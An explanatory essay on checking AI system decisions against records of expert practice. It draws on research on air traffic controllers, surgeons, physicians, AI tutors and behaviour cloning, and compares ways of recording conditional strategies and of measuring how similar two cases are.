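Experts also change methods when no rule is involved. In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues compared two retired controllers, called Alpha and Zulu, in a NASA simulation of flights arriving at Atlanta. Each handled the same traffic in the same airspace and had to get aircraft to a set point within 25 seconds of the scheduled time while keeping them safely apart.

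In most trials, Alpha adjusted speeds and told pilots to follow the published descent procedure, while Zulu mainly assigned altitudes. In an especially demanding trial, both sent more aircraft off their routes by giving them headings to fly. Alpha did this 5 times, up from an average of about once per trial, and Zulu did it 15 times, up from an average of 4.5. But Alpha relied more on altitude instructions than before, while Zulu relied on them less.

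The busy controllers in the invented example refused turns, whereas Alpha and Zulu gave more of them, probably because their goals were different. Alpha and Zulu needed to delay aircraft, and Kraut and colleagues point out that a heading is quick to give and leaves the work of getting the aircraft back on course for later. The controllers in the example were worried about that later work. A library that recorded only the traffic level and the action would appear to contain contradictory advice about busy sectors.

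Zulu's method may have been better. In the demanding trial, Zulu's aircraft flew about 12 miles further than the minimum and came fairly close to each other twice, compared with 17 miles and four times for Alpha's. Kraut and colleagues chose these two controllers because observers had noticed that they worked differently, and examined only one demanding trial in detail, so the comparison can't show how common such differences are. But it does show that two experienced controllers can respond differently to the same pressure, so a check built on one controller's records might flag the other's normal practice.

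Policing provides similar evidence. Boulton and Cole (2016), in *Adaptive flexibility*, asked 23 British firearms officers to describe a challenging incident in detail. The 12 experts had a median of 17 years in the role and the 11 novices had 21 months. All the experts described changing their role, position or tactics as events unfolded, but only four novices did. In one adaptation, two officers entered a house because an injured victim was inside, although guidance favoured surrounding the house and waiting for more officers. One novice prioritised access to a baton gun, as the procedure advised, but later decided that speed and freedom of movement would have been more useful.

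Eleven of the 12 experts also described falling back automatically on standard drills, compared with five of the 11 novices. The experts could follow procedure without much thought, which left them more attention for noticing when it no longer fitted. These findings rely on officers' memories of their own incidents. The experts had also received much more specialist training, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of training.

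The psychologists Hatano and Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise in 1986. Routine expertise is the ability to carry out familiar tasks efficiently and well. Adaptive expertise combines that mastery with the ability to find new solutions when a problem falls outside the routine (Sartori, Watsjold and colleagues, 2026, *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation*). *Exploring adaptive expertise in residency*, a study of trainee doctors treating older patients in emergency departments, concludes that no practitioner is an adaptive expert in every circumstance, so a reviewer could not tell from an "adaptive expert" label in the library which of a controller's decisions were adaptations.

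### What experts leave out when they explain

Asking experts for their reasons helps, but they leave out much more than they realise. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The table shows how much of the procedure each one described.

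| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The team, which included the learning researcher Richard Clark, attributes the gaps to automation. After years of practice, people perform parts of a task without conscious attention and can no longer easily describe them. One decision point on the list was how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm, the kind of judgment a reviewer would most want to know about.

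To find out what the surgeons had omitted, Sullivan and colleagues used cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what they noticed, decided and considered at each point. The full list of steps came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it leaves out anything they failed to mention even then. They may therefore have omitted more than the table shows. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because they come from only three surgeons and one interviewer.

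*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used a broader list of steps, which three additional surgeons helped to supply, for another procedure, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. The list had only five decision steps, and the three surgeons who taught the procedure omitted 73 percent of them on average. In the interviews, prompting raised the share of all steps that an expert described from 44 to 66 percent. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared ways to describe the insertion of a shunt into the main artery of the thigh and found this kind of interview about 70 percent more complete.

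A good interview recovers a lot, but one expert still leaves out about a third of the steps. The colonoscopy analysis also took about 30 hours, which is too long to repeat for every case in a library. Developers would do better to save such interviews for very important decisions or those on which experts disagree. For the rest, a reviewer shouldn't treat an empty "reasons" field as a sign that the expert had no reason.

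People's actions can reveal some of what they don't say. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, had 30 people work with AI agents on 600 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could send the agent messages and edit its plan or work directly. An agent's success rate on charts rose from 66.4 to 68.0 percent when it learned only from the messages, and to 75.6 percent when it learned from all the person's actions.

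Even then, the agents learned some kinds of expertise much better than others. Wang and colleagues counted the requirements that an agent met only after learning from a person, and those that it still met only with the person's help. For abstracts, the agents learned 70 to 74 percent of the expertise about surface form and terminology, but only 42 to 43 percent of the expertise about fitting the text to its context and framing the problem. For charts, they learned 94 percent of the requirements about web-page code, but missed 50 to 60 percent of those about colour and what to emphasise. A language model graded the work, so these figures depend partly on its judgment.

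The pattern resembles the surgeons' omissions because what is easy to state is also easy to pass on. This makes checking AI decisions against past cases both more necessary and harder. An AI system can learn an expert's vocabulary and format without learning when the expert would act differently, and a reviewer may mistake the polished result for expert judgment.

### Why more records do not settle the question

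Suppose a library recorded what a controller would do in every possible situation. It would still not show what the controller was trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They write

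$$p(R)=\pi$$

where *R*, the reward function, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person values it. The planner *p* turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy *π* is the resulting behaviour, and it is the only one of the three that an observer can see.

Take a controller who always has an aircraft descend instead of turning it. Two opposite explanations fit:

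$$\begin{aligned}
R(\text{descend})=1,\quad R(\text{turn})=0,\quad &\text{choose the highest score} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{descend}\\
R(\text{descend})=-1,\quad R(\text{turn})=0,\quad &\text{choose the lowest score} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{descend}
\end{aligned}$$

A controller who chooses descents may prefer them and act sensibly, or may dislike them and always do the opposite of what they want. Reversing both the goals and the reasoning leaves the behaviour unchanged. In fact, any goals fit any behaviour, because the controller could ignore the goals and take the same actions regardless.

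Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the reversed explanation or an empty one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the reasoning. The reversed explanation is hardly longer than the original, since it needs only a couple of minus signs. The empty explanation, that the controller values nothing and just acts this way, is about as short as an explanation can be. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account would be longer, because it has to state how strong each human bias is and when it applies.

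The same record of expert actions can fit more than one plausible explanation. An air traffic controller who refused a turn may have judged correctly that there was no time to bring the aircraft back on course, or may have had plenty of time and overestimated how long the turn would take. The record would be the same in both cases, but only the correct refusal is a good precedent for similar conditions.

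Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto e^{\text{value of the action}}$$

Assuming noisy rationality excludes the controller who always does the opposite of what they want, but it goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a program that made this assumption could conclude from the overprescribing in the MYCIN study that the physicians valued the additional drugs for their own sake. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that such inferences can be very fragile when the assumed link between goals and behaviour is wrong.

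Even if experts were perfectly rational, their actions would not fully reveal their rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of different reward functions that all lead to the same optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if an observer sees experts in sufficiently different environments, the conclusions can carry over to a new environment even when the exact rewards remain unknown. This is a good reason to collect cases from both quiet and busy sectors, but it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which arises because people are not perfectly rational. An expert's beliefs about how the world works are also partly hidden, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) can derive only bounds on what an agent will do under changed conditions.

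The most useful assumptions for a case library are about people rather than mathematics. Developers can assume that controllers put separation ahead of punctuality, that the reasons they give are mostly true if incomplete, and that colleagues can recognise many of each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some such assumptions. Developers should write down the assumptions they make, because the records cannot confirm them and a reviewer may have good grounds to reject one.

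A reviewer doesn't always need to know the expert's goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that a program can imitate an expert without identifying the expert's rewards. If the new situation matches an old one in every way that matters, copying the old decision is reasonable. The expert's goals and reasons matter when something has changed and the reviewer must judge whether the expert would have decided differently.

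### Why the average expert is a poor standard

Averaging many experts' decisions does not necessarily remove individual quirks and leave good practice. Sartori and colleagues interviewed 11 experienced paediatric emergency physicians at one American hospital about when they admit children with asthma attacks and when they send them home. Each physician described one straightforward recent case and one difficult one.

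The physicians defended their departures from usual practice case by case. They considered how confident the family was about caring for the child, which colleagues had assessed the child and whether enough respiratory therapists were on duty. Several had learned to fear asthma in teenagers after seeing some deteriorate quickly. Yet when Sartori and colleagues showed them a chart of the whole group's admission rates, adjusted for how ill the children were, many treated the average as the ideal. One wanted to be "perfectly average", at least in how long patients wait for a decision and how many return after going home. A few objected. One, who had comforted junior colleagues when they cried over their figures, worried that they would aim for the average instead of doing what they thought was right.

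Sartori and colleagues argue that some of this variation reflects adaptive expertise and that hospitals should expect or even applaud it. That is plausible for the decisions that depended on the family, but less convincing for others. One physician might reassess a child early and send them home because a shift was ending, and another suspected that doctors decide faster at night with less information. The study did not compare these decisions with what happened to the children, so it can't show which departures were justified.

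The average admission rate doesn't show the physicians' strategy either, because different strategies can produce the same rate. Suppose physicians admit every child whose family cannot watch them overnight and send home every child whose family can, and the two groups are equally large. The admission rate is 50 percent. An AI system that tossed a coin for each child would also admit about 50 percent, as would a system that did the opposite of what the physicians do. But a physician who saw four times as many children from the first group as from the second would admit 80 percent and look like an outlier, despite treating every child as their colleagues would. Adjusting for severity doesn't solve this, because the children in one group need not be sicker than those in the other.

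Averages are also misleading when good experts have different preferences. Wang and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the criteria people applied to abstracts and charts were also important to most others doing the same task. The rest were personal. For example, one person liked lists in an abstract and another avoided them. Agreement is therefore a sensible standard only for the shared criteria.

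An unusual admission rate is still a good reason to look more closely, and Sartori and colleagues suggest going through group figures with physicians patient by patient. The same approach suits an AI system: a reviewer can use its overall rates to choose which decisions to examine, but should compare each decision with what experts did under the same conditions. For that, the library needs conditional strategies, which state the options, when each applies and what to do if a condition fails.

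## Recording strategies that change with the situation

A conditional strategy for the two crossing aircraft might read: "If the sector is quiet, turn the second aircraft behind the first. If it is busy, have one of them descend. If it is busy but another aircraft occupies the lower altitude, turn the second aircraft anyway and ask a colleague to watch it." An AI system's proposal to turn the second aircraft agrees with this record unless the sector is busy and the lower altitude is free.

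To record such strategies, a panel can agree on everything it would accept in a particular case, specialists can write general rules that link situations to responses, or a program can learn to predict an expert's actions. The choice affects what a reviewer may conclude, because a panel could accept a turn that breaks a written rule and that a particular controller would never choose.

### Admissible sets in the lung cancer study

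In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built admissible sets for 40 hospital cases as references for what an expert panel would accept. They used these sets to evaluate MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an AI system that drafts treatment plans for physicians to review. Treatment guidelines gave no clear recommendation in 26 of the 40 cases, so checking a plan against them would often have shown little about whether it was acceptable.

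The panel consisted of 20 chief physicians from 15 institutions and six disciplines, including surgery, radiology and pathology. They saw each patient's history, test results and diagnosis, but not the treatment that followed or its outcome, which protected them from hindsight bias. They worked in three rounds.

1. Each expert independently identified the clinical problem, the goals of treatment, the missing information and the main dangers.
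2. Three or four experts reviewed each case. An item needed two votes out of three, or three out of four.
3. Three experts voted on each of the 116 items that remained unresolved. If an expert accepted an action only under some condition, that condition went into the final rule.

This produced 240 rules, six for each case. The panel accepted 139 of them outright and 101 only under stated conditions, so a library that stored only the action would have lost the conditions on 42 percent of the rules. The references also list prohibited actions and fallbacks, and record reasonable disagreement where more than one strategy had a clinical basis.

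One of the AI system's own plans included such conditions. It was for a 68-year-old patient who depended on oxygen and had a serious lung disease and a suspected return of the cancer. The plan put cautious local radiotherapy first. If tests confirmed the cancer and showed that the patient could tolerate treatment, the physicians would go ahead. If the tests ruled this out, they would switch to gentler palliative care. If the results stayed unclear, they would keep to the cautious option and reassess.

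#### How a plan gets its score

The six rules for a case cover the clinical problem, the treatment goal, missing information, treatment options, safety and follow-up. A judge gives the plan 0, 1 or 2 points on each rule, and the score is

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points on rule *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, which is 2 for follow-up and 3 for everything else. A plan that uses a restricted treatment without meeting its condition gets 0 on that rule. If a plan correctly uses a listed fallback, or takes one side of a recorded reasonable disagreement, the rule drops out of both sums and the plan loses nothing.

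An average like this can hide a dangerous mistake. When all six rules apply, the weights add up to 17, so a plan that gets 0 for safety and full marks on everything else still scores 100 × 28/34, or 82. The study therefore added an all-or-nothing test with nine conditions, which a plan fails if it misses any condition that applies.

#### What the comparison found

In the study, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine cases, for a total of 2,250 plans. They worked on three cases unaided, three with reference material retrieved by a language model, and three with a plan from the AI system. Three language models then scored every plan three times.

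| Physicians' support | Average score | Passed the all-or-nothing test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 44.1% |
| Retrieved reference material | 61.05 | 61.3% |
| The AI system's plan | 66.27 | 70.2% |

The AI system helped physicians most with naming treatment options and their conditions, raising their scores by about 21 points over unaided work. On its own, writing in the physicians' format, it scored 19 points higher than the average physician who had its help, and used fewer words. Its full reports averaged between 94.7 and 97.7, depending on the judge, while plans from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 53.2 and 74.3.

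These gaps are hard to interpret because the score counts only what a plan states. A physician who would obviously stop a harmful treatment loses points if the plan doesn't say so, and the surgeons who taught colonoscopy showed how much experts leave unsaid. The physicians may also have rejected some of the AI system's suggestions for good reasons, but the study did not record which suggestions they read, adopted or refused.

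To test whether the score was clinically meaningful, Wang and colleagues asked two thoracic surgeons to rate the overall acceptability of 120 of the plans. The correlation between score and rating was 0.671, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This is good evidence that the score tracks something surgeons care about. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, though, because the sample mixed plans by physicians, the AI system and other comparators. If the surgeons preferred plans by one kind of author, and those plans also scored higher, a correlation would appear even if the score could not separate good plans from bad ones by the same author.

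In another test, the researchers took 36 plans and deleted passages that the rules called for. Removing everything that earned full marks on a safety rule should lower a plan's score by nearly 18 points, but the average score fell by only 0.66, and 15 of the plans scored higher than before. The remaining text may still have covered some of the deleted points, or the judges may have been generous. Either way, the score is not yet a reliable way to detect that a plan has lost an important condition.

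The researchers also tested whether the AI system's plans changed when the situation did. They made 48 scenarios from 16 of the cases by altering facts such as a safety constraint, and wrote six requirements for each scenario before seeing the plans. Language-model judges found that the plans met all six requirements in 13 scenarios and had a clear gap in 12. The other 23 needed a clinician's review. Two physicians who checked these verdicts agreed with each other on 67 percent of the requirements, but each agreed with the judges on only 40 percent. The verdicts are therefore too uncertain to show how well the system adapts, but the design is worth copying, because a system whose plan stays the same after an important fact changes can't be following a conditional strategy.

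#### What the panel did not list

All of this took place offline, on cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty and already used in development or evaluation. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes. Nine of the authors work for Medlinker, the company that built the system. The paper states that they took no part in developing the scores or in the blinded assessments, but one of them helped analyse the data and draft the paper.

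The most important limitation for validation is that the panel may not have thought of every sound treatment. If a plan meets the panel's conditions, a reviewer can conclude that these experts would accept it in this case. If a plan proposes something the panel never considered, the reviewer can conclude only that it is not on the panel's list. The experts did consider and reject the prohibited actions, so a reference should record these separately from actions the panel did not discuss.

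### Written rules for types of situation

Unlike an admissible set, which applies to the case the panel studied, a rule can cover every situation of a certain type. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) propose judging conversational AI against such rules instead of recorded expert responses. They argue that recorded conversations contain too few rare situations, and that comparing wording with a reference answer is too strict when many replies would be acceptable. Each rule has the form "if this situation occurs, the response must meet this criterion".

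They tried this on AI tutors that help students with school mathematics, using 12 rules developed with teaching specialists.

| Topic | What the tutor must do |
|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 1. Avoid revealing new information<br>2. Ask one leading question<br>3. Give help in small portions |
| Unclear replies | 4. Ask what the student means |
| Explanation | 5. Explain and adapt to the student |
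| Distraction | 6. Return to the problem |
| Emotions | 7. Respond to the student's feelings<br>8. Encourage the student |
| Checking steps | 9. Treat a wrong step as wrong<br>10. Treat a correct step as correct |
| Finishing | 11. Accept a correct final answer without interrogation<br>12. Summarise the solution |

The student's behaviour determines which rules apply. For example, rules 1, 2 and 6 apply when the student makes an off-topic remark, and rules 11 and 12 apply when the student gives a correct final answer.

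A language model plays the student, and at each turn a program picks one of nine behaviours with equal probability. This makes rare situations much easier to study. If real students changed the subject once in 100 turns, 900 recorded turns would contain about nine examples, while equal sampling would produce about 100. However, the conversations change direction abruptly, and the overall score does not estimate everyday performance. Equal sampling also cannot produce situations that nobody listed.

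The results are more useful to a reviewer than a single grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, followed the rules 82 percent of the time when its instructions included them, but followed the rule to ask about unclear replies only 47 percent of the time. No other model tested did better on that rule.

#### Can every criterion be unambiguous?

SIT-Eval works only if anyone who reads the conversation can tell whether the tutor met the criterion. Its developers tested a language-model judge on artificial dialogues in which the tutor had deliberately followed or broken particular rules. The judge was right in 84.4 percent of 3,145 verdicts, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

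Accuracy was 99 percent for the rule on returning to the problem after a distraction, but 79 percent for giving help in small portions, 77 percent for not revealing information and 72 percent for explaining and adapting. The developers' checklist requires more than 80 percent on each rule before use. The three rules that fall short accounted for 38 percent of the verdicts in the test, and two of them concern how much help to give, which is central to this style of teaching.

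One published dialogue shows why the criterion is difficult. The student has to work out how much money Gerald receives. The tutor says that Gerald gets three parts of the total and asks how much that is, and this reply is labelled a violation of the rule against revealing information. The student then asks about the weather. The tutor mentions the three parts again and repeats the question, but this time the reply is labelled compliant. A reasonable explanation is that the information was no longer new. But the rule works only if its wording makes clear that repeating information is allowed and the judge keeps track of what the tutor has already revealed.

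Recognising the situation can be just as hard, and the 84.4 percent does not measure how well this is done, because the judge is given the instruction that the simulated student was following, along with the rules to apply. Real students would not come with such an instruction. In the dialogues, "I don't understand" counts as an unclear reply, so the tutor must ask what the student means, while "I'm stuck" counts as being stuck, so the tutor may offer a hint. A teacher could easily treat these as the same situation.

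Following a clear rule can still lead to the wrong response. In another dialogue, a student asks twice for help with an early step and then gives the correct final answer. The tutor asks to see the first step, and the judge marks violations of rules 11 and 12. The judge has applied the rules correctly, but a good teacher might suspect that the student guessed and ask the same question. The rule about correct answers doesn't account for what happened just before the answer, much as the separation rule doesn't account for the controller's workload.

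Mussabayev and colleagues are right that one recorded response is a poor standard for an open-ended conversation. But their rules can replace past cases only where people reliably recognise both the situation and the required behaviour. Elsewhere, a developer still needs cases to find out what a rule means and when experts would break it. A response that passes the check has met a written requirement, which for the tutors came from one Western teaching tradition, but the student may not have learned anything.

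### Models trained on an expert's actions

Behaviour cloning avoids writing the strategy down at all. A program takes *N* recorded situations *s<sub>i</sub>*, each with the expert's action *a<sub>i</sub>*, and searches for the function *f* that predicts the actions with the smallest total error:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(s_i),a_i\big)$$

Here *L* measures how far a prediction is from what the expert did. A checker can then compare an AI system's proposal with the model's prediction for the same situation.

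Good training data are hard to get from real air traffic because controllers resolve most conflicts before they become visible in the flight records, and they also turn aircraft for other reasons. Guleria, Tran and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, therefore used a realistic simulation of a sector near Singapore. Two controllers, using only turns, resolved 612 and 571 conflicts. For each controller, the researchers trained five models that ran in sequence, each passing its prediction to the next as an input.

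| What the models predicted | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft to turn | 95.1% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Where to start the turn | 0.38 nautical miles off | 0.52 nautical miles off |
| Heading angle | 5.15° off | 3.66° off |
| Greatest distance from the route | 1.18 nautical miles off | 1.63 nautical miles off |
| Where to rejoin the route | 93.6% correct | 99.2% correct |

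Controller A turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point in 432 conflicts, so always predicting that choice would have been right 71 percent of the time. For controller B, always predicting the most common choice would have been right 57 percent of the time. The models learned more than each controller's general habit.

Their accuracy may still be inflated, because at least two of the inputs listed in the paper can't be calculated until the controller has acted. One is the distance from the crossing point to where the turn began, and the other is the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller chose to turn. A checker needs a prediction based only on what was known beforehand, and the paper doesn't show how accurate that would be.

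Most of the model's errors in predicting which aircraft would be turned occurred when both were about equally far from the crossing point and the controllers seemed to choose at random. In such a conflict, a proposal that differs from the prediction is no worse than one that matches it. A checker should therefore ignore a mismatch when the model gives the two aircraft nearly equal probabilities.

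#### One model per expert or one for the group

In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019) at Delft University of Technology studied how well a model of one person's decisions applies to other people. They recorded 12 novices controlling simulated traffic, half of whom had taken an introductory course. The models received a diagram of the speeds and headings that would avoid a conflict, and predicted the type, direction and size of each person's instructions.

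The researchers measured success with a correlation coefficient that gives 0 for uninformative predictions and 1 for perfect ones. A model that always predicts "left" scores 0 even if 95 of 100 turns were to the left. The average score was 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. People who behaved more consistently were easier to predict.

The first participant's model scored 0.72 on that person's later decisions and 0.37 on everyone else's. Five of the 12 models worked best on the person they came from, while others did about equally well on everybody. *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020), a journal article on the same experiment, also reports a benefit of individual models over general ones.

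A model of an individual controller makes sense for software that advises that controller, who may be more willing to accept familiar solutions. But if it is the only standard for checking decisions, it is as one-sided as a library of one controller's cases. Merging everyone's decisions can be worse. Suppose that half the controllers turn an aircraft 20 degrees left and half turn it 20 degrees right. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, which is no turn at all, and the aircraft stay in conflict. It is safer to keep a separate model for each expert and count how many predict something close to the AI's proposal. The count roughly shows the range of normal practice, although experts may also accept solutions they would not choose themselves.

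#### Situations outside the training data

A cloned model usually gives an answer even when its training examples include nothing like the situation. The models for controllers A and B combine the results of many decision trees, each built from past examples. They could not predict a descent, because the controllers were not allowed to order one. They also could not predict that a controller would refuse to turn either aircraft in a busy sector, because the researchers had asked for a turn in every conflict.

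Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, extended the work to eight controllers and tested the models with random errors added to the data. With up to 7.5 percent noise, the models still predicted the choice of aircraft with more than 92.7 percent accuracy. They therefore tolerate small disturbances to familiar conflicts, all of which came from the same few crossing points. The result is little evidence of how they would perform in storms or much heavier traffic. A checker based on cloning therefore needs a separate test of whether the new situation resembles the training data, and should return no result when it doesn't.

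Guleria also found signs of a conditional strategy that averages would have hidden. Controller B usually acted about nine minutes before the aircraft would have come too close, but only about four minutes before in some conflicts where B turned one aircraft away from the other instead of behind it. At one crossing, most controllers preferred to turn the westbound aircraft because, they explained, it entered their sector first and so gave them more time to act. A model that had learned only this preference would keep predicting it even if the sector boundary moved and the westbound aircraft no longer entered first.

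### Interviews about specific incidents

Interviewers can recover such reasons with the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. The method is a form of cognitive task analysis in which the interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times, rather than through a task in general.

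1. The expert chooses an incident in which their own judgment made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer puts the events on a timeline, checks it with the expert and marks the points where a different decision was possible.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve and which other options they considered.
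4. The interviewer changes details of the incident and asks whether the decision would have changed too.

In an invented interview about the refused turn, the controller explains that they noticed three more aircraft about to enter the sector and expected all three pilots to call within two minutes. They considered turning the second aircraft but decided against it because they might be talking to someone else when it needed to turn back. They would have accepted the turn if a colleague had been free to watch the aircraft. The written record contains the cue, the rejected option and the condition that would reverse the decision, none of which appear on the radar track. A reviewer can see from it that the refusal supports rejecting a turn proposed by an AI system in a similar sector, but not when a second controller is available.

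An expert who is asked what other options they considered may invent one if they feel expected to name an alternative. Klein's fire commanders often reported that they had not compared options, because they recognised the type of fire and went straight to a workable response. The interviewer should accept "none" as an answer and record separately which alternatives came up during the incident and which came up only in the interview.

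Experts know how the incident ended, so they may remember early warning signs as clearer than they were. Replaying the radar and radio recordings, and pausing before each decision, can help separate what the controller could have known from what they learned later. The method also favours memorable incidents over routine ones. When experts say what they would have done if details had been different, they are predicting their own behaviour, so it is worth having other experts judge the same variations.

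### Choosing a form

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do, how much expert time is available and how varied the situations are.

| Form | Best suited to | Expert time | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible set | High stakes, several sound options and a limited number of cases | High for every case | The panel would accept this decision in this case |
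| Situation-and-response rules | Recurring situations that people recognise easily | Moderate at the start, then mostly upkeep | The decision meets the written requirement |
| Cloned model | Many similar decisions with plenty of records | Low if suitable records exist, high if experts must produce them | These experts would probably have done something similar |
| Incident interview | Rare, serious or disputed decisions | High for every incident | The expert's reasons apply here too, if the conditions match |

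It is easy to underestimate how much expert work an admissible set requires. In the lung cancer study, the second and third rounds alone took 142 case reviews and 348 votes, or about 12 expert judgments per case. That much work is reasonable for treatments that could kill a patient, but it would be wasteful for thousands of routine decisions, most of which experts would make in much the same way.

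A control centre with limited expert time could train models on routine conflicts and use them only to select unusual proposals for review. It could write rules for situations that controllers recognise without argument, such as a declared emergency. It could reserve interviews for incidents in which good controllers disagreed or departed from procedure, and use the conditions revealed in those interviews to choose which variations a panel should judge.

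When situations are both varied and dangerous, a cloned model should not approve a decision by itself, however accurate it was in testing. It has the fewest examples of the rare situations where a mistake would do the most harm. If the centre can't have a panel review every decision, the panel should review those rare cases first and leave the routine ones to the model.

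## Finding comparable cases and working out what they support

Whatever form the records take, a checker has to decide which differences between a new proposal and a stored case matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, and that the key is to work out which ones are important. For example, two conflicts between aircraft may involve the same airlines on the same day of the week but share nothing that affects whether a turn is sensible.

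Suppose that the library holds four past decisions about proposed turns, with three facts about each. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Decision | Predicted separation (miles) | Aircraft in the sector | Minutes to closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| B | Accepted | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| C | Rejected | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| D | Rejected | 8 | 18 | 5 |

A checker can look for the cases most similar to a new proposal and copy their decisions. Or it can test whether the new situation is at least as favourable to a decision as one in which experts already made that decision.

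### Measuring similarity

The usual way to measure similarity is to add up the differences between two situations, after scaling each feature so that miles and minutes are comparable:

$$\text{distance}(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{|x_k-y_k|}{r_k}$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* and *y<sub>k</sub>* are the values of feature *k* in the two situations, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the range of that feature in the library, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight. The ranges in the example are 3 miles, 6 aircraft and 4 minutes. A proposal with 7 miles of separation, 15 aircraft and 7 minutes, or (7, 15, 7) for short, has this distance from case A when all the weights are 1:

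$$\frac{|7-7|}{3}+\frac{|15-12|}{6}+\frac{|7-6|}{4}=0+0.5+0.25=0.75$$

The table compares equal weights with weights of 2 for separation, 4 for traffic and 1 for time.

| Case | Decision | Distance, equal weights | Distance, weights 2, 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B | Accepted | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| C | Rejected | 1.25 | 2.08 |
| D | Rejected | 1.33 | 3.17 |

With equal weights, the nearest case is A and the checker accepts the turn, but with the other weights, the nearest case is C and the checker rejects it. Neither choice of weights is obviously wrong. A vote among the three nearest cases accepts the turn by two to one with either set of weights, though the number of cases that vote is a separate choice.

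Leaving out a feature can do more harm than giving it a poor weight. Suppose nobody recorded the traffic, and the AI system proposes a turn at (7, 20, 6). The proposal matches case A exactly on separation and time, so the checker approves it. But A's sector had 12 aircraft and this one has 20. If the checker includes the number of aircraft, with equal weights, the distance to A rises to 1.33 and the nearest case becomes D, a rejection, at a distance of 0.92.

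Similar problems arise in real data. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken studied 30,584 decisions by the Dutch office that determines whether people are medically fit to drive. Clear rules settle many applications automatically. The study covers the others, which medical experts decide. The researchers measured how much two applicants differ in each field of the medical record.

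| Fields | Dissimilarity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, or both empty | 0 | Neither applicant has diabetes |
| Only one filled in | 1 | One applicant has a heart condition |
| Different text | 0.75 | Doctors described two heart conditions differently |
| Different numbers | Difference divided by sum | Eyesight scores of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.2 |
| Different dates | Days apart divided by 10,000, up to 1 | Dates a year apart differ by about 0.04 |

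Some of these choices make unlike applicants look alike. One date field records when a diabetic last had an episode of low blood sugar. An applicant who had one last month and an applicant who had one 13 months ago differ by only 0.04, although a doctor might well think the difference important. Any two different notes are 0.75 apart, whether they describe nearly the same condition or a mild one and a severe one.

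#### Comparing written descriptions

Text embeddings offer a finer comparison of notes. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and it produces similar lists for passages with similar meanings. A program can then compare two lists, *u* and *v*, by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be used to search a large library of interview notes without first turning them into numbered fields. But notes with similar wording and subject matter can still differ in what matters. "Refused the turn because three aircraft were about to enter" and "accepted the turn although three aircraft were about to enter" share nearly all their content, so they may well score as close matches. It is safer to embed only the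 description of the situation and compare the decisions separately.

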